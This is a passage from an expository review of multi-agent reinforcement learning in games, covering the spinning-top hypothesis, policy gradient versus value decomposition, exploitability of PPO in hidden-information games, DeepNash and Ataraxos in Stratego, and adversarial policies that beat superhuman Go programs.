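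The shape matters for training. A learner that only has to beat its latest version can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever, but one that has to beat all three at once must find the champion, the strategy that beats them all. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version of this for games whose strategies fall into layers, where everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. If each new strategy must beat the whole training population, a population as large as the widest layer is always enough to keep making progress. Learners that start high up, where the layers are narrow, need fewer opponents. This would explain why AlphaStar gained from both starting with human play and training in a league.

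The middle of the top can contain enormous cycles of strategies. Two StarCraft players could each use harmless early movements to signal a number to the other, look up the two numbers in a table, and then play so that the player listed as the winner wins. Players can produce any table of wins and losses this way, including one in which all the strategies form a single cycle, provided they can signal enough bits while both results are still possible. For tic-tac-toe, the construction works for every table of 47 strategies. For ten minutes of StarCraft II, Czarnecki and colleagues count at least 36,000 bits, which gives a cycle of at least $2^{36000}$ strategies. No training method could work through a cycle that long. The hypothesis can therefore explain the practical success only if learners avoid most of these strategies, which is plausible because players using them are trying neither to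 win nor to lose.

Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents in each of eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The agents were search programs of varying strength, some of which tried to lose. The clusters were largest at medium skill. In simple learning experiments on these samples, small populations cycled, while populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategy in almost every case, though no population size helped in a purely cyclic game. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

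These board games all have perfect information, so each side has an optimal strategy that needs no randomness, and one would expect a narrow top. StarCraft II and Dota 2 hide information, though, and the hypothesis did worse in the two test games where players have to be unpredictable. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces among several fields, the clusters kept growing with skill, and a three-card version of poker looked similar. Czarnecki and colleagues explain Blotto's shape by its symmetry. Reordering the fields doesn't change the game, so the strongest players have to choose at random among all possible orders. StarCraft isn't symmetrical in this way, but its players also need to be unpredictable.

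The ninth game Czarnecki and colleagues studied was StarCraft II, but their data came from 900 agents in AlphaStar's league. They acknowledge that their results describe the league's geometry more than the game's. Each agent had trained to beat earlier ones, which could not adapt in response, so the training procedure produced some of the ordering by skill. A fairer sample would include strong agents from unrelated projects. If those agents beat each other in long cycles, that would be evidence against the hypothesis for StarCraft.

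### What policies can represent

In team games, PPO performs about as well as value decomposition, even though PPO discards its data after a few passes and value decomposition reuses data from earlier play. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?* that policies can represent solutions that decomposed values cannot.

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that value decomposition can't represent the payoffs of the permutation game. In the two-agent version, each agent chooses action 1 or 2, and the team earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. Value decomposition requires that the agents' individually best actions together make up the best joint action, but here (1,2) and (2,1) are equally good. If the first agent rates action 1 above action 2, then (2,1)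 can't count as best. If both agents are indifferent, all four joint actions count as best, including (1,1), which earns nothing.

Policy gradient has little trouble with this game, the shared-payoff version of matching pennies with one player's actions relabelled. If the first agent favours action 1, the second learns to play action 2 more often. This makes the first favour action 1 more strongly, and they end at (1,2) with a reward of 1.

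The exception is when both agents start with the same probability of choosing action 1. Both then move towards choosing the two actions with equal probability and stay there, earning one half on average. Agents that share a network and have no input to distinguish them can never do better. Fu and colleagues therefore either give each agent its own network or use a shared network that takes the agent's identity number as an input.

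The proof is weaker evidence against value decomposition than it seems, because a team can act optimally as long as an optimal joint action has the highest estimated value. Suppose QMIX estimates the value of (1,2) as 1 and the value of each other joint action as 1/3. These estimates satisfy its slope condition, and the joint action with the highest estimate, (1,2), is optimal. If the data cover all four joint actions equally, no estimates that satisfy the condition have a smaller squared error. But estimates of 0 for (2,2) and 2/3 for each other joint action also satisfy the condition and have the same error, and they lead both agents to choose action 1 and earn nothing. QMIX may therefore find an optimum or miss it, depending on how training goes. The proof doesn't establish Fu and colleagues' conclusion that value decomposition can't represent optimal policies in this game.

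In larger tests, policy gradient beat CDS, a strong value-decomposition method, in five football drills. In Hanabi with two to five players, it matched or beat two value-based methods given the same amount of play. These results fit the explanation that value decomposition limits which solutions a method can represent, but the methods also differ in how they explore and which data they use, and those differences could also explain the results. On SMAC, carefully tuned QMIX matches PPO, so the limits of decomposition seem to matter little there. A sharper test would compare PPO's lead on tasks with several incompatible solutions to its lead on tasks with only one. If the lead were just as large on tasks with one solution, representation would not be the cause.

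Learning can also fail to find a solution that the policies can represent. In the climbing game, PPO's policies can represent (A, A), but training moves them away from it.

Independent policies can hold only one solution at a time. Two agents that choose independently can't play (1,2) half the time and (2,1) the other half, because they would pick the same action in half of all rounds. Fu and colleagues remove this limit by letting each agent see the actions that earlier agents have just chosen. The same kind of conditioning leads to the best joint policy in some convergence proofs. On one SMAC map, two marines trained this way learned to take turns attacking, so that only one fired at any moment.

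### Exploitability in five games with hidden information

Representation can't explain success in competitive games, because the theoretical problem there is that policies cycle. In theory, a penalty for moving away from a fixed policy makes the policies converge instead of cycling, and many PPO implementations already include such a penalty as an entropy bonus. If this is why PPO works in competitive games, a larger bonus should make it less exploitable, until the bonus starts to distort the policy.

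*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind. Earlier studies mostly measured exact exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states (situations as one player sees them), or played agents against each other in large games. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games with 6 to 27 million information states, usually in under two minutes. One is a version of liar's dice. The others are tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex with the opponent's moves hidden, each in two versions that differ in what happens when a player tries to use an occupied cell.

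They compared three general-purpose policy-gradient methods (PPO, magnetic mirror descent, and a relative of PPO called PPG) with four methods designed for games:

- NFSP approximates fictitious play with neural networks.
- PSRO repeatedly trains a best response to an equilibrium mixture of its earlier policies.
- ESCHER minimises regret separately at each information state.
- R-NaD regularises learning towards a reference policy that it updates from time to time.

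In each game, each method got three runs with each of 50 random settings, then ten new runs with each of its five best settings. That makes 200 runs for each of the 35 combinations of method and game, or 7,000 in all. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

None of the four specialised methods did better than the policy-gradient methods, which performed about equally. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases, but PSRO and ESCHER were mostly far behind. In the four board games, PSRO's median setting had an exploitability of about 0.99 or 1, where 1 means that a best-responding opponent always wins. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

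The weight of the entropy bonus had a large effect. The policy-gradient methods did best on average with a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Researchers who used the defaults would have concluded that PPO fails in such games, and many papers do present it as a weak baseline.

The finding supports the regularisation hypothesis but does not prove it. Good play in these games usually involves some randomness, so an entropy bonus could also help by keeping the policy unpredictable or by making it explore more. To separate these effects, researchers would have to check whether policies trained with a small bonus cycle.

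Exploitability is also low only in relative terms. Networks trained with Rudolph and colleagues' version of magnetic mirror descent played respectably but had not found an equilibrium after 10 million steps. Their approximate exploitability was 0.14 in one tic-tac-toe game and 0.20 in one Hex game. At 0.20, a best-responding opponent wins 60% of its games. A classical method that stores the whole strategy as a table reached 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same two games.

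Rudolph and colleagues also acknowledge that four of the five games resemble each other, that they tested only one version of each competing approach, and that all the methods still seemed to be improving when training stopped. They had also predicted the result before tuning the competing methods, and one of them, Samuel Sokota, had introduced magnetic mirror descent. They published every run and all the settings, so supporters of the other methods can look for better settings.

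Large batches are a less convincing explanation for stability. A larger batch reduces the noise in the gradient but leaves its average direction unchanged. Even with exact gradients, which are equivalent to an infinitely large batch, the players in matching pennies spiral outwards. Large batches could help indirectly, by keeping noise from overwhelming the effect of weak regularisation. But in the five games, PPO did well with batches of between 128 and 8,192 decisions, far fewer than the millions that OpenAI Five used.

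### Stratego

Stratego is a much larger test of the same idea. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ ways, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learned from scratch to play at the level of human experts.

DeepNash used R-NaD. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes its training as a loop of three steps: add a penalty for departing from a reference policy, train until play settles, and make the resulting policy the new reference. The penalty can help each round settle, and replacing the reference avoids tying the final policy to the first reference.

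DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, consider this weaker evidence than it seems. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games, but by then most players had left Gravon, and its opponents were far below the top human level. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

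Sokota and colleagues' own system, Ataraxos, learned by playing against its current self, without human games or a league. Its move network learns through an update much like PPO's, with clipped probability ratios and a KL penalty for diverging from the policy that collected the data. A second KL penalty pulls it towards a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. The regularisation strength and update size both start high and shrink together during training, so that the updates never become too large for the regularisation to control. The system plays about 5 million moves between updates.

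Ataraxos's performance depended on how fast the regularisation fell during training. Play stayed weak when it fell too slowly. When it fell too fast, Ataraxos improved quickly at first, but its policy then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. In tests with three runs each, removing the schedule for either the regularisation or the learning rate materially changed performance.

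Ataraxos also searches before each move. A separate network generates guesses of the opponent's hidden pieces, and the system plays out candidate moves from many of these guesses, then makes one more regularised update to the policy for that position. Search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 without search to 2,218. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the trained policy, the rating fell to 1,733. They explain that the search then exploits quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

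In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned an extra \$100 for each win. This was a much harder test than AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games. Training Ataraxos cost less than \$8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost \$3 million to \$4.5 million.

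Search only partly explains these results. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the network without search beat Niemeijer by 26 games to 21, with 3 draws. The same general method, with search, averaged 24.4 points in five-player Hanabi, compared with 23.0 for MAPPO. So regularised self-play can reach the top human level in a large game with hidden information, and a league is not always necessary. These results do not establish how close Ataraxos is to an equilibrium, because one person, however skilled, can explore far fewer counter-strategies in twenty games than a program could by training for millions.

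### Superhuman Go programs that lose to trained opponents

Agents could also win because beating people is much easier than playing an equilibrium. An agent only has to do better than the opponents it meets, who make mistakes and rarely know its weaknesses.

Go provides the clearest evidence. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They don't play Go well, but they lead KataGo into serious blunders. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without computer help. KataGo remained vulnerable even after training against the attack.

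With a win worth 1 and a loss $-1$, KataGo's exploitability was therefore more than 0.94 out of 1. KataGo learned through search-guided self-play, so this isn't a direct test of PPO. But Go should be a favourable case, since it has no hidden information and its equilibrium needs no randomness. The result also complicates the spinning-top picture, because a poor player with the right style beat a superhuman one, and style is supposed to matter little near the top. Either Go has more cycling at high levels than results on small boards suggested, or KataGo is further from the top than its results against people imply.

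AlphaStar could therefore be rated above 99.8% of human players and still have almost any level of exploitability. Exploiters in its league searched for weaknesses throughout training, which gives some reason to expect it to be less exploitable, but KataGo's failure after similar training shows that this approach can leave the central flaw in place. The second agent beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games, so OpenAI Five was highly exploitable.

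This explanation would be less plausible if strong agents usually proved hard to exploit when someone trained an opponent against them. So far, the Go programs and the Pokémon agents have proved exploitable. In the five games that Rudolph and colleagues studied, though, the less exploitable agents generally also won more matches. Equilibrium-like play may therefore be one way to become strong.

### Is equilibrium the right yardstick?

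If agents can beat champions while far from equilibrium, distance from equilibrium may be the wrong measure of success. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper wins every round, despite being much more exploitable. In team games, an equilibrium can be a poor result, like (B, B) in the climbing game. Czarnecki and colleagues add that many games from classical theory lack the structure of the games people play, so their difficulties may not matter for building agents for real games. On this view, cycling in matching pennies is little reason to expect similar problems in StarCraft.

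Rudolph and colleagues argue for using exploitability to evaluate agents in two-player zero-sum games. A designer often doesn't know which opponents an agent will face, and there may be no stable population to train for. Win rates against a chosen set of opponents can mislead when strategies beat each other in cycles. An agent with zero exploitability at least breaks even on average against any opponent, if it plays both sides equally often. Rudolph and colleagues also accept part of the opposing argument, because they expect success in large games to depend on playing well in unfamiliar situations rather than on matching an equilibrium numerically.

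The stronger argument for caring about equilibrium is that PPO's success in one game doesn't show which settings will work in a new one. In the five hidden-information games, the usual entropy bonus from single-agent work would have produced a much more exploitable policy, and good results against a few familiar opponents might have hidden the problem. A convergence theorem that covered neural networks would give some assurance in advance. Without one, designers have to test each new agent.

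How much this matters depends on how the agent is used. On an anonymous ladder, opponents change every game and can't prepare, so the average win rate measures what the designer wants. If opponents can study the agent or train against a copy, the worst case matters more, as KataGo's losses to human experts show. For cooperative agents, the equivalent risk is poor play with an unfamiliar partner, which exploitability doesn't measure.

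Designers can also check robustness without proving convergence, because exploitability can be measured on the finished policy, however it was trained. Software can now compute it exactly in games with tens of millions of information states. StarCraft II and Stratego are far too large for exact computation, so designers can only find lower bounds by training opponents against the policy.
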